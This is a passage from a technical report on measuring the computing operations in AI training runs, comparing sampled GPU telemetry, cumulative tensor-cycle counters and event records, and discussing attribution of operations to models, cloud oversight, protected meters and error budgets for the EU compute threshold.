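The V100 is several generations old, and its two-chip test system had none of the network traffic, failures and long pauses of a cluster with thousands of GPUs. The models trained on random tokens for a fixed number of steps, and real text could change the data values and therefore the energy per operation. PyTorch also counted model operations, so an estimator calibrated on runs that do not recompute activations would overestimate the total for a run that does.

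Each test used a single number format, 16-bit on the V100s and 32-bit on the Jetson. On the A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured 0.53 picojoules per additional 8-bit integer operation and 0.77 per additional 16-bit operation. An estimator calibrated on 16-bit work would undercount 8-bit operations by about 31%. A run that mixes formats would need a separate calibration for each.

These accuracy figures also assume a cooperative operator. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power measurements alone only weakly constrain the amount of computation when the operator is uncooperative.

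## What continuous counters and event records would correct

The energy used per operation remains uncertain with power readings, so tensor pipe activity is still the better basis for estimating total compute, provided the meter avoids the timing errors of sampling. It can do so with a cumulative counter that runs continuously or with event-driven measurement that records each piece of work when it happens.

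### Four designs on one workload

Suppose an H100 sits idle for an hour except for a 2-second burst of 16-bit matrix multiplication at a random moment in each minute. The clock runs at 1.5 GHz during bursts and 345 MHz between them, and the tensor pipes are active in 80% of cycles during a burst. Each of the chip's 132 SMs therefore has 1.2 billion active cycles per second during a burst. At 4,096 operations per active cycle, the whole chip performs 6.5×10^14 FLOP per second. The 60 bursts last 120 seconds in total, so the chip performs 7.8×10^16 FLOP in the hour.

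| Design | Readings or records in the hour | Typical timing error |
|---|---|---|
| Point samples every 30 seconds | 120 | 48% |
| Point samples every 5 seconds | 720 | 16% |
| Gap-free 30-second averages of activity, with point samples of the clock | 120 | 9% |
| Cumulative counter, read at the start and end | 2 | 0% |
| A record for each multiplication | about 70,000 | 0% |

Point samples every 30 seconds catch four of the 60 bursts on average, and catching two or six would be ordinary. Polling every five seconds catches 24 on average. Polling every second takes two readings in each burst, and the error nearly disappears. Faster polling therefore works well once the interval is shorter than the bursts, but the operator has to know how short the bursts are, and neither DCGM nor NVML can sample at intervals below 100 milliseconds.

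The window averages miss no activity, so their 9% error comes entirely from point-sampling the clock. If a burst falls within one 30-second window, the chip goes through 12.7 billion cycles in that window, of which 2.4 billion are active, so the activity reading is 0.19. To get back to active cycles, the operator multiplies 0.19 by 30 seconds and by the clock frequency, which averaged 422 MHz over the window. A point sample of the clock gives 345 MHz 14 times out of 15, which makes the burst look 18% too small. One time in 15, it gives 1,500 MHz, which makes the burst look more than three and a half times its true size.

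Over 90 days of the same pattern, the 48% error would fall to about 1% and the 9% error to 0.2%. The last two designs therefore offer little extra accuracy for a long run with irregular bursts. They are more useful for short jobs, spot checks, and work that stays synchronized with the readings. In that last case, a longer run doesn't reduce the error.

### Why a count of cycles needs no clock reading

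A Tensor Core performs a fixed number of operations in an active cycle, whether that cycle lasts half a nanosecond or three. If N_i is a running total of active tensor cycles in number format i, added up over all SMs, and k_i is the number of operations that one SM performs per active cycle in that format, then the total is

C = k_1 · ΔN_1 + k_2 · ΔN_2 + …

where ΔN_i is the last value of the counter minus the first. Neither the clock frequency nor the length of the run appears in the formula.

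DCGM's activity reading starts as a count of this kind. Pedersen and colleagues explain that the GPU counts active cycles and total cycles over a window and reports their ratio. The operator needs the clock frequency only to convert that ratio back into a count of active cycles.

In the earlier example, the SMs of 1,024 H100s at an activity of 0.40 and a clock of 1,650 MHz go through 2.31×10^20 active cycles in 30 days. Multiplying by 4,096 gives 9.5×10^23 FLOP, the same as the calculation from OFU. If half of those cycles were in FP8, where k is 8,192, the total would be 1.4×10^24 FLOP, which also matches the earlier figure. A single counter for all formats would give the same reading in both cases, so the design needs one counter for each value of k.

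Cumulative counters also work well when readings are missing. If a network failure stops the readings for ten hours, the first reading afterwards includes everything the chip did in the meantime. With separate activity readings, the operator would have to guess how much the chip did during those hours.

The counter has to be large enough that it doesn't return to zero between readings. At 10^15 operations per second, a 64-bit count of operations would return to zero after about five hours, and an operator who read it once a day would lose most of the total. A 64-bit count of active cycles, summed over all the SMs of an H100, would take more than two years to return to zero.

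### The start and end of a job

Some timing error remains if the readings don't line up with the start and end of the job. Suppose a ten-minute job starts and ends partway through 30-second windows. If the operator counts both windows in full, the total can include almost 30 seconds of other work at each end, and leaving them out can omit as much of the job's own work. The error is up to 60 seconds in 600, or 10%, if the chip works equally hard before, during and after the job. Over a 90-day run, the same 60 seconds is less than 0.001%.

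Reporting delays can make this worse. Wassermann and colleagues ran a short task while nvidia-smi displayed counter-based readings every 90 seconds, and the data transfers showed up one interval late. Matching those readings to jobs by their printed times would have placed the work 90 seconds too late. That error is serious for a ten-minute job but harmless for a month-long one.

Reading the counter when the job starts and again when it ends removes nearly all of this error. NVML's GPM interface, which Wassermann and colleagues used, already works this way. A program takes a sample before and after the work, at least 100 milliseconds apart, and the result covers the whole interval between them.

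### What operators can read today

NVIDIA's chips already contain counters of active tensor cycles. A thread on the company's developer forum, *What is the different between “SM…”*, describes two of them. One covers the multiplication pipe, and the other covers the whole tensor unit. The second can read slightly higher on recent chips because the unit also handles some instructions that do not multiply matrices. The readings are very close in practice, but a meter should use the counter for the multiplication pipe.

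An operator can subtract one energy total from another on these chips but cannot do the same with tensor cycles, because the available tools do not report the totals. GPM calculates its readings from counters that run continuously, so it misses no spikes in load, but Wassermann and colleagues reported in January 2026 that users cannot retrieve the raw values. DCGM supplies interval averages. NVIDIA's detailed profiler has a sampling mode that shows how tensor activity changes over time, but according to another forum thread, *Timeline View of Using PM Sampling to Get Tenso Core Utilitation*, it offers only the average and the maximum, as percentages of the peak.

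For now, the closest substitute is a GPM reading over the whole job, multiplied by the job's duration and its mean clock frequency. The mean is easy to get if the operator locks the clock, though this somewhat slows the job or increases its energy use. Otherwise, the operator has to calculate it from frequent samples.

There is some evidence that counter-based readings track a chip's work better than sampled ones. Wassermann and colleagues found that, in data from 208 H100s, GPM's GPU utilisation metric correlated with power at 0.86, against 0.79 for the sampled metric in nvidia-smi. Part of the improvement may come from finer resolution, since nvidia-smi rounds to whole percentages. Neither metric measures operations, so the comparison provides little evidence about the accuracy of a FLOP total.

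### When counters take turns

A continuous counter loses its main advantage if it has to take turns with others, which is called multiplexing. DCGM's counters do this on some chips. Processors need multiplexing because they can count hundreds of kinds of event but have few physical counters. The Intel processors that Banerjee and Kalbarczyk describe have three fixed counters and eight programmable ones per core.

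Monitoring software fills the gaps by scaling. If a counter was assigned to an event for t_on seconds out of t_total, the estimate is

count · t_total / t_on.

Scaling up a count to cover the time the counter was off gives the right total if the event was equally frequent during that time. In the workload of 2-second bursts, suppose the counter alternates between tensor cycles and another quantity every five seconds. A burst that falls entirely within a tensor-cycle turn is counted double, and one that falls entirely within the other turn is missed. The typical error over the hour is 11%, even though the counter is accurate while it is on.

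Banerjee and Kalbarczyk's tests suggest that the error grows with the number of events, averaging around 45% with 29 events and 58% with 35. Their correction method, BayesPerf, keeps counting some events for two successive turns and uses known relations between quantities to estimate the events that aren't being counted. For example, memory traffic should equal the data fetched after cache misses plus the data other devices transfer directly. In their main evaluation, BayesPerf cut the average error from 40.1% to 7.6%.

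These figures come from CPUs, and the error in a long total would probably be much smaller. BayesPerf was designed for software that has to make decisions from moment to moment.

A compute meter can usually avoid multiplexing rather than correct for it. In NVIDIA's example for the T4, an older data-centre GPU, DCGM can record tensor activity together with SM activity and 32-bit pipe activity. Adding the separate 16-bit or 64-bit pipe means the counters must take turns. On the V100, even SM activity and tensor activity have to alternate. A DCGM command lists the compatible groups of metrics for each chip, so an operator can check before a run and leave out any metric that would interrupt the tensor counter.

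### How software records each piece of work

Event records come from the software that sends work to the chip. When a training script calls PyTorch to multiply two matrices, PyTorch normally passes the operation to an NVIDIA library, which selects a kernel, and the driver places that kernel in a queue for the GPU. A monitoring program can record an event at any of these stages.

At the driver stage, a monitoring program can use NVIDIA's profiling interface, CUPTI, to register a callback, a function that runs every time software asks the driver to start a kernel. The callback's timing shows when the kernel was requested, but the GPU may start it later. After the kernel finishes, CUPTI can also supply a record of its name and actual start and end times. PyTorch's profiler uses these records.

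A list of kernels and their times does not include the number of operations. That number can be calculated from the tile sizes in the names of NVIDIA's newest kernels, but Pedersen and colleagues found that the names of two older families, XMMA and CUTLASS, lack some of the necessary details.

At the PyTorch stage, a tool called FlopCounterMode calculates the number of floating-point operations from the dimensions. When the developer switches it on for a section of the program, it intercepts each operation, applies the formula for its type and adds the result to a total. For a matrix multiplication, it adds 2MNK, which excludes padding.

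Take one layer that turns 4,096 numbers per token into 16,384, in a batch of 8,192 tokens. The forward pass takes

2 × 8,192 × 4,096 × 16,384 = 1.1×10^12 FLOP.

The backward pass contains two more multiplications of the same size, one to find how the layer's inputs should change and one for its parameters. The total is 3.3×10^12 floating-point operations, and the formula 6PD gives the same result for the layer's 67 million parameters.

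If the developer recomputes activations, PyTorch repeats the forward multiplication and FlopCounterMode counts it again, for a total of 4.4×10^12. The developer can find the amount to deduct for the EU threshold by counting one step with recomputation and one without. Neither count needs a GPU, because PyTorch can trace a step using only the dimensions of the matrices.

The event record with the least overhead is a log of completed training steps. If every step processes the same number of tokens through the same layers, the developer can count the operations in one step and multiply by the number of steps. Mixture-of-experts models may need more care, since computation can vary with how the model distributes tokens among its experts.

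### What event records cost

Collecting detailed records slows training. Pedersen and colleagues call the overhead of profiling tools "non-trivial" but give no figure. They also note that developers use these tools for selected runs. At one NVIDIA lab, the training software can profile a few steps at the start of a job and store the result.

Measuring the exact operations of each kernel in hardware takes even longer, because the profiler may have to run the kernel several times to collect all the counters. In another forum thread, *Calculating utilization (core load) of Tensor core and cuda core seperately*, a user wanted to measure tensor activity during normal operation. The reply recommended DCGM, which does not force kernels to run one after another.

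The amount of data can also be a problem. In *Part II* of a study of hardware that could verify how developers use AI chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) assume that a chip runs ten kernels per second and that each record takes 1 KB. At that rate, 1,024 chips would produce about 80 TB in 90 days, and 100,000 chips would produce 1 GB every second. Ten kernels per second is probably too low for many training runs. If each kernel lasted a millisecond, the 1,024 chips would produce about 8,000 TB in the same period.

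A compute total does not require that much detail. Software could add up the operations on each chip and store one subtotal per minute for each number format. At 100 bytes a minute per chip, 90 days of records for all 1,024 chips would take up about 13 GB. But nobody could later recalculate the subtotals if one of the formulas turned out to be wrong.

Gaps in coverage are harder to fix than data volume. FlopCounterMode counts only work that passes through PyTorch, and only when someone has turned it on. It counts zero FLOPs for operations that have no FLOP formula, which can include custom kernels that developers write to speed up their models. A hardware counter would register that work without cooperation from the training software.

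Formulas can be wrong as well as missing. Megatron-LM overcounted threefold because it used a formula for a whole architecture, and that formula did not fit the model. Counting individual multiplications is less prone to this error, because a narrower matrix yields a smaller number. But a single unrecognised kernel that runs in every layer could make the total far too low. A count of tensor cycles would provide the same check on these totals as OFU did on Megatron-LM's.

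Event records can also explain an unexpected reading. OFU for a job on 256 H100s at the NVIDIA lab was lower than the developers expected. A profile of the job showed more than 23,000 messages passing between the machines' CPUs because a debugging option had been left on. Removing it raised OFU by a factor of 2.5. The option had slowed the training without adding matrix multiplications, so neither a cycle counter nor FlopCounterMode would have overstated the operations. An estimate from GPU-hours and an assumed utilisation would have given the slow version 2.5 times as many operations for the same work.

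### A precedent in operating systems

Operating systems made a similar change in how they measure processor time. Event-based accounting reads a precise clock whenever the processor switches programs, instead of relying on the timer ticks described earlier. A program that runs for one millisecond between two ticks is then recorded as using one millisecond instead of none.

Sun Microsystems' Solaris recorded such changes with a feature called microstate accounting, which was on by default from Solaris 10 in 2005. Linux has measured each program's total running time in this way since it adopted a new scheduler in 2007. By then, processors could read precise clocks quickly.

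In a common configuration, Linux still samples at ticks to estimate how much of a program's time went to its own code and how much to the operating system working on its behalf. It then scales the two estimates so that they add up to the precisely measured total. Developers can choose exact accounting for both parts, but Linux then does extra work every time a program calls on the operating system.

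A compute meter could make the same compromise. A cumulative counter would supply the total number of tensor cycles, and less frequent samples could divide that total among number formats. Errors in the division would still affect the FLOP count, because k differs between formats, but the total would include every burst. Unlike processor time, which is the difference between two clock readings, an operation count also depends on knowing what the chip did in each cycle.

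### Protected meters and signed logs

Several researchers have proposed building such counters into chips for regulatory use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes "secure meters" that would count quantities such as arithmetic operations and tensor core usage. AI chips already have performance counters for similar quantities, but users can reset them. A secure meter would allow a reset only under agreed conditions, such as a licence renewal.

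The total also has to survive a power failure. Flash memory keeps its contents without electricity, but it is slow and wears out if a chip writes to it constantly. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total about once an hour and using a capacitor that stores enough energy for a final save when the power fails. Without the capacitor, each failure would erase the record of half an hour of work on average, so ten failures in 90 days would make the total about 0.2% too low. They also mention rounding the total up whenever the chip restarts, which would make it too high instead.

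The chip would sign a reading to show where it came from, computing the signature from the reading and a private key that never leaves the chip. An inspector with the matching public key can check that this chip produced the signature and that nobody has altered the reading since. The signature does not make the reading more accurate. If the meter applied the 16-bit value of k to 8-bit work, the chip would sign a total that was half the true one.

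Petrie and Aarne propose adding a separate "guarantee processor" to each chip or its network connection to keep a log of operations. Each entry would contain a 16-byte chip identifier and a 12-byte total, so a log covering a million chips would need only about 30 MB. They assume that each processor already has a count of its chip's operations, whether from performance counters, the kernels' code or power readings. Any error in that count would carry over into the log.

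Parts of this already exist. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes a service that regularly collects DCGM telemetry from enrolled machines, so gathering readings from many sites is practical. Petrie and Aarne report that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on signed records of the software and data used in training. They also mention an early prototype of their own design, but it measures power.

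A protected meter that counts operations is further from deployment. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifies on-chip compute metering as "requires R&D" and cites an earlier review that found no working prototypes. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a meter, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that hardware built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of development until those chips replace older ones in frontier training.

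Adapting the existing counters would be the cheapest option. Ansari considers it suitable for domestic regulation where operators cooperate, but the weakest option where they do not. A cooperative provider would get most of the accuracy benefit if NVIDIA made raw tensor-cycle totals available separately for each number format. The chips already count active tensor cycles, so part of this might need only a software change.

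### Errors that finer timing leaves in place

Better timing cannot correct a wrong number format, remove padding, or determine which operations count under a law. The table lists the main errors and the measure that would remove each one.

| Source of error | What removes it |
|---|---|
| Bursts between readings | Gap-free averages, a cumulative counter or event records |
| Readings in step with the training loop | A cumulative cycle counter or event records; gap-free averages still need a correct mean clock |
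| Point samples of the clock, or separate averages of clock and activity | A cumulative count of active cycles |
| Missing readings | A cumulative counter that has not reset |
| Windows that overlap the start or end of a job | A counter reading or event record at those moments |
| Counters that take turns | A counter reserved for tensor cycles |
| Loss of the total when power fails | A saved total in permanent memory |
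| Wrong number format | A separate count for each format |
| Tile padding | Operation counts from the original matrix dimensions |
| Recomputed activations | A count with recomputation switched off, or labels on repeated work |
| Missing or wrong formulas in software | Correct formulas, checked against a hardware count |
| Unclear rules on which work belongs in the total | A legal definition and records of what each job was for |

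## Assigning measured operations to a training run

A meter records how many operations a chip performed, but the legal thresholds apply to the operations that went into one model. A chip may work on several models in the same week, so even with a perfect count, someone has to decide which operations belong to which model. Erben and colleagues see this as the main drawback of hardware-based estimates, which capture the compute used by any training method, however unusual, but cannot show where particular operations went.

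### From job records to a run total

Large clusters use a job scheduler, a program that assigns chips to the jobs people submit and records when each job started and ended. If every chip has a cumulative counter, the operations of job j are

C_j = the sum, over the job's chips, of (count at the end − count at the start),

and the total for a training run is

C_run = w_1 · C_1 + w_2 · C_2 + …

where w_j is 1 if the job counts towards the model and 0 if it does not. The meter supplies each C_j. The weights come from records of what each job was for, and one wrong weight adds or removes an entire job.

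The first formula works only if each chip runs one job at a time. According to Erben and colleagues, operators cannot currently measure GPU utilisation separately for programs that share a chip. If one program trains a model in 16-bit while another serves users in 8-bit, they suggest applying the 8-bit peak to both, a deliberately cautious choice that doubles the count for the 16-bit work. A developer can avoid the problem by running training on separate chips, though this may slow communication between the programs.

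A long run also consists of many jobs, because machines fail and engineers stop runs to change settings. NVIDIA's 711-hour run on 6,144 GB200s took 174 jobs. Developers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and after a failure they resume from the latest one and repeat the steps since then. If checkpoints are c minutes apart and failures come every F minutes on average, each failure loses about c/2 minutes of work, so roughly c/(2F) of the work is repeated. With a checkpoint every ten minutes and a failure every three hours, that is about 3%. Erben and colleagues put the failure rate for 100,000 GPUs at one every 30 minutes, which would raise the repeated share to about 17% unless the developer saved more often.

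A hardware count includes both the lost steps and their repeats, while the formula 6PD counts each token once. There is a good case for deducting the lost steps, because they did not affect the final model. Erben and colleagues would likewise leave out branches of training that the developer discards. The training software logs which steps the run repeated.

### Several clusters and merged models

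A developer may train a model in one data centre and fine-tune it in another. Each data centre's scheduler has its own job numbers, so the developer needs a record that links every checkpoint to the one it started from. Without this record, the developer can leave operations out of the total or count them twice.

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8×10^24 FLOP and makes three copies. It trains each copy on a different subject with another 5×10^23 FLOP, then averages the three sets of parameters into one model. The chips performed 9.5×10^24 operations in total. If the developer adds up the full history of each copy, it counts the base model's training three times and gets 2.55×10^25, well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once and adding the work unique to each copy.

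They make an exception for models that a developer combines into a mixture of experts. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP, the largest single total, instead of 10^26. They argue that such combinations mostly reuse existing abilities, but concede that a developer could hide operations this way. The exception also fits poorly with a threshold on cumulative compute, like the EU's.

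### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning jobs are easy to overlook because they are often small. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, in which the model learned from example answers, took about 3.5×10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the original training, so omitting it would hardly change the total. Omitting fine-tuning would matter more for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, because they estimate that its compute was split about 80% to original training and 20% to fine-tuning.

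Reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trying things and receiving scores, causes a different problem because much of the work is inference, which means running the model to produce outputs without changing its parameters. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the operations that update parameters would have missed 99.8% of the work. Erben and colleagues would include the self-play because the moves depended on the model's state at the time and would have been much less useful for training another model.

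### A 2% meter and a 20% question

Inference also produces synthetic data, and how the compute used to generate it is assigned can matter far more than the meter's accuracy. Suppose a cluster's meter records 1.2×10^25 FLOP over a year, accurate to 2%, and the job records divide that total as follows.

| Work | Operations (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Original training | 8.8×10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.2×10^24 |
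| Generating synthetic training data | 1.8×10^24 |
| Evaluations and failed experiments | 1.2×10^24 |

Training and fine-tuning come to 9.0×10^24 operations. Including the operations used to generate the synthetic data raises the total by 20%, to 1.08×10^25. A metering error of 2% in either direction would put the lower total between 8.8 and 9.2×10^24 and the higher one between 1.06 and 1.10×10^25. The EU threshold of 10^25 falls between these ranges, so whether the run exceeds it depends on whether the synthetic data count, not on a metering error of this size. Under the Commission's rule, they count if they are not publicly accessible, which cannot be determined from chip readings.

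The records also have to cover data that the developer threw away. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 200 billion parameters would use about 1.8×10^24 FLOP to generate 4.5 trillion tokens. If the developer kept a tenth of them and calculated the compute from the finished dataset, the result would be 1.8×10^23 FLOP, and the run would appear to be below the threshold. Erben and colleagues point out that rejection rates vary so much that there is no fixed amount of compute per sample. A meter works better than a formula here because its count for the generating job includes the rejected samples.

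If the developer bought the data or generated them through another company's online service, it cannot meter the operations involved because they ran on chips it cannot read. If the developer trains two models on the same private data, the full 1.8×10^24 operations used to generate the data may belong in both totals, so run totals can add up to more operations than the chips performed.

To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues propose that, unless the regulator asks, providers need not track minor components in detail if together they make up less than 20% of training compute. In the example, generating the synthetic data accounts for 17% of the higher total. If the Commission combined this allowance with its own definition, a provider might not have to track the work that determines whether the total exceeds the threshold.

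### What a cloud provider can see

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which can independently observe how much the developers use. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers to find out what they can see.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes |
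| Cluster | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance |
| Individual machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers collect it |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No, by design |

A training run's compute can be estimated in two ways. Theoretical compute is the hardware formula, N · L · H · U, with an assumed utilisation. The provider can calculate it from invoices, which are hard for customers to alter. Empirical compute replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements, such as readings of how busy each chip was.

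Suppose a customer rents 8,000 H100s for 50 days. The chips could perform 3.4×10^25 operations at their 16-bit peak. With an assumed utilisation of 34%, theoretical compute is 1.16×10^25 operations. If measurements show that the chips averaged 25% utilisation, empirical compute is 8.5×10^24 operations.

Heim and colleagues assume 34% utilization in an example where a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP per second, that many chips would perform about 1.6×10^26 operations, and about 38,000 would be enough for the run. They may have assumed a lower peak. A provider that used 60,000 chips as its cutoff for examining customers could overlook some who can reach the threshold.

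Both estimates cover a customer's whole use of the cluster, so Heim and colleagues treat them as upper bounds for any single run. Theoretical compute is an upper bound only if the assumed utilisation is high enough. In the example, a customer who reached 45% utilisation would perform 1.54×10^25 operations, a third more than the calculated maximum. The bound also covers only one provider, so if a developer splits a run between two cloud companies, the total can exceed what either could have recorded.

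Network traffic can narrow the estimate. Machines that exchange large amounts of data are probably working on the same job, and heavy traffic to the outside may mean that machines elsewhere are taking part. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare the purpose of their largest jobs. The provider would then compare the declarations with the chips' behaviour and follow up on unclear cases.

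### Recognising training from telemetry

Such a comparison needs software that can recognise training without seeing the code. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier for this purpose. It reads nine signals through NVML once a second:

- GPU utilisation and memory utilisation
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw and temperature
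- the clock speeds of the SMs and the memory
- the rates at which the chip sends and receives data over PCIe, its connection to the rest of the machine

The dataset contains about 445,000 sets of readings from 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of 400 decision trees. It divides the readings into 30-second windows and uses features such as average power and how regularly the signals repeat. Testing kept all windows from a run together, so the classifier was never tested on a run that had supplied some of its training data.

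The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training runs and mistook 3.1% of other work for training. Rahman and Tajdari present this as the result for operators who disguise nothing, but 421 of their 1,404 runs were disguised training. The test used 1,396 of the 1,404, so it must have included at least 413 disguised runs. Accuracy is probably higher for cooperative operators. Rahman and Tajdari report 100% accuracy on ordinary runs when the classifier was trained on data from the same GPU models, and an average of 97.6% on kinds of ordinary work missing from its training data. Detection was much less reliable for some forms of disguised training that were also missing from that data.

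The tests were small compared with frontier training. No run used more than eight GPUs, and the average run took about five minutes of GPU time. Tests this short can hardly represent the pauses, evaluations and restarts in a run of several months.

### What a classification error does to the total

An accuracy of 98.2% doesn't mean that the operation count is accurate to 1.8%. Let s be the share of a cluster's operations that are really training. If the classifier's mistakes are spread evenly over the operations, the relative error in the training total is

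0.0306 · (1 − s)/s − 0.011.

The first term is other work that the classifier counts as training, and the second is training that it misses.

| True share of training | Error in the training total |
|---|---|
| 90% | −0.8% |
| 50% | +2.0% |
| 25% | +8.1% |
| 10% | +26% |

On a cluster that mostly serves users, a small share of a large amount of inference is enough to inflate the training total considerably. An operator who knows both error rates can correct for this. If the classifier labels L operations as training out of a total of A, the corrected figure is

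(L − 0.0306 · A) / (0.989 − 0.0306).

In the last row of the table, L is 12.64% of A, and the formula returns the true 10%. But the formula is only accurate if the error rates hold for that cluster, and rates measured on a laboratory's mixture of short jobs may not.

Mistakes may also be concentrated in one type of job. If the classifier is wrong about 2% of windows at random, the operator can label each job by the majority of its windows, and the errors practically disappear. But if it consistently mistakes a month-long inference job for training, the majority vote doesn't correct the error, and the whole job is added to the total. Job records are a better safeguard here, because the operator can check them when a large job gets an unexpected label.

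Training operations may belong to different models, and the classifier cannot distinguish a final run from a failed experiment. It would probably correctly label a job that generates synthetic data as inference, but the Commission may still count that job toward the training threshold. The classifier is therefore most useful for checking a developer's declarations and would be a poor substitute for them.

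### A log that travels with the data

The operation log that Petrie and Aarne propose would also record the connections between chips. A protected component, which they call an Interlock, sits between each chip and its network connection, so that all data entering or leaving the chip pass through it. The log works as follows:

1. Each chip restarts with empty memory, and its Interlock opens a new session with its own identifier and a count of zero.
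2. As the chip works, the Interlock adds up its operations.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the Interlock attaches its complete log.
4. The receiving Interlock adds any chips that are new to its own log. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher count.

Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips passed on only a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add this to its own 2,000, making 5,000. With separate entries, A's log has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. When two logs have different counts for the same chip, the higher count is the one to keep, because counts only rise and the higher one is therefore more recent.

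Data from outside the cluster also need a log entry, since earlier computation may have produced them. The Interlock records the amount of data and a hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. An auditor who has inspected the dataset and found that people wrote it can publish the same hash. A model or dataset that leaves the cluster can carry a signed copy of its log. A developer who later trains on that dataset, or merges that model with a related one, could combine the logs and count any shared work only once. For the three merged copies in the earlier example, this would automatically give 9.5×10^24.

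The log covers everything that could have influenced the result, which is more than a law includes. If a chip ran safety evaluations before joining a training run and did not restart in between, the log would count those operations toward the run. Petrie and Aarne note that the log can miss work on outputs that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at synthetic reasoning examples. The Commission counts discarded samples, so the log may also be too narrow.

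### Readings that the operator controls

All these methods depend on honest readings, but the counter values are currently collected and passed on by software that the operator controls. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the H100 has no sealed usage log and that someone with full control of the host machine can alter its counters. The accuracy figures for OFU, power estimates and the classifier therefore apply only when the operator reports the readings honestly. Rahman and Tajdari state the same limitation for their own result, and would want protected counters, signed readings and a way to confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

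A regulator has to find evidence outside the operator's own telemetry to support the readings, because neither finer sampling nor a better formula helps with this problem.

### The case for audits and records

Until protected meters exist, regulators can compare records from different sources. A training run leaves traces in scheduler logs, cloud invoices, electricity use, checkpoints and the training software's own output, and falsifying all of these consistently is harder than changing one number. The Commission can already request technical documentation. Erben and colleagues add that EU whistleblower protections also cover breaches of the AI Act, so employees who know that a declared total is wrong can report it. Auditors can also use code, file records and interviews to establish what each job was for.

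However, comparing estimates is a coarse check. Erben and colleagues found that hardware-based and parameter-based estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across the 23 models that had both. They would treat a discrepancy of more than ten times as implausible. At 20%, the missing synthetic data in the earlier example would be too small to detect this way.

Cloud records also have gaps. The cloud provider may belong to the same company as the developer, and Erben and colleagues report that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where EU authorities would need help from other governments. The researchers suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers for usage data as evidence of compliance.

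Detailed logs can expose trade secrets, and Petrie and Aarne expect that inspecting them by hand would take skilled engineers a lot of time. They describe two ways to limit the exposure. The operator could keep the logs on site and open them only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or regulators could receive the logs after a delay, when the methods in them are no longer new.

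### The case for independent measurement in treaties

Audits work within a country because a regulator can demand documents, question staff and impose fines. A government that has signed a treaty on AI training has none of these powers over developers in another country, whose own government may want the training to continue. Petrie and Aarne accept that trusted intermediaries such as cloud providers could verify compute use under domestic regulation, but argue that for international agreements there may be no organisation that every party would trust to see its AI programme so closely. The parties would then need measurements they could check without relying on the operator or on each other.

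The parties could use protected meters if they can inspect the design and detect tampering. Monfared and colleagues explore an alternative that requires no trusted hardware in the GPU. An outside party sends the chip tasks of known difficulty, such as multiplying large matrices, and times the answers. Slow answers suggest the chip is busy with something else. The tasks themselves use computing time and electricity. Monfared's team describes the results as indicators of use, not proof. The results also show only how busy a chip is, so they are a much less direct measure of operations than tensor pipe activity.

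The case for independent measurement is strongest for the chip total, because instruments can in principle measure it without anyone's cooperation. Attributing operations to a training run independently is harder, because it requires knowing what each job was for. A treaty could make this knowledge less necessary by limiting all computation on a cluster, or all training, instead of the compute behind a particular model. The parties would then need fewer records from the developer, but the limit would also cover work that current laws leave out, such as failed experiments.

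## How metering error changes the outcome of a threshold rule

Most compute totals are too far from a threshold for a metering error to move them across it. A model trained with 10^26 operations would still measure above the EU's 10^25 threshold if its meter read 50% too low. Near the threshold, the outcome depends on the size of the errors and on whether they are random or biased.

### An error budget for a 90-day run

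An error budget lists the sources of error in a measurement, gives each a size and combines them. This example covers a 90-day pre-training run in which the meter reads each chip every 30 seconds and the chips work 40% of the time. The developer recomputes all activations and repeats 3% of the steps after failures. The meter loses 5% of its readings and stores them as zeros. The biases below are relative to the number of model operations. The last column assumes the developer has good records and corrects each bias, though not perfectly.

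| Source of error | Random error | Bias before correction | Uncertainty after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling every 30 seconds | 0.24% | none | 0.24% |
| Missing readings | small | −5% | 1% |
| Padding of large matrices | none | +2.5% | 1% |
| Recomputed activations | none | +33% | 2% |
| Steps repeated after failures | none | +3% | 0.5% |
| Combined | 0.24% | +34% | 2.5% |

The biases multiply to 0.95 × 1.025 × 1.333 × 1.03 = 1.34, so the uncorrected total is 34% too high. The uncertainties in the last column are independent, so they partly cancel. Their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.5%.

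Recomputation is the largest term before and after correction. Reading the chips every five seconds would cut the sampling error from 0.24% to 0.1%, but the combined uncertainty would still be 2.5%.

Assuming the wrong number format could cause a larger error than anything except recomputation. If half of the active cycles ran in FP8 and the operator counted them as 16-bit, the total would drop by a third and end up 11% below the true figure, which would look roughly right only because two large errors had offset each other.

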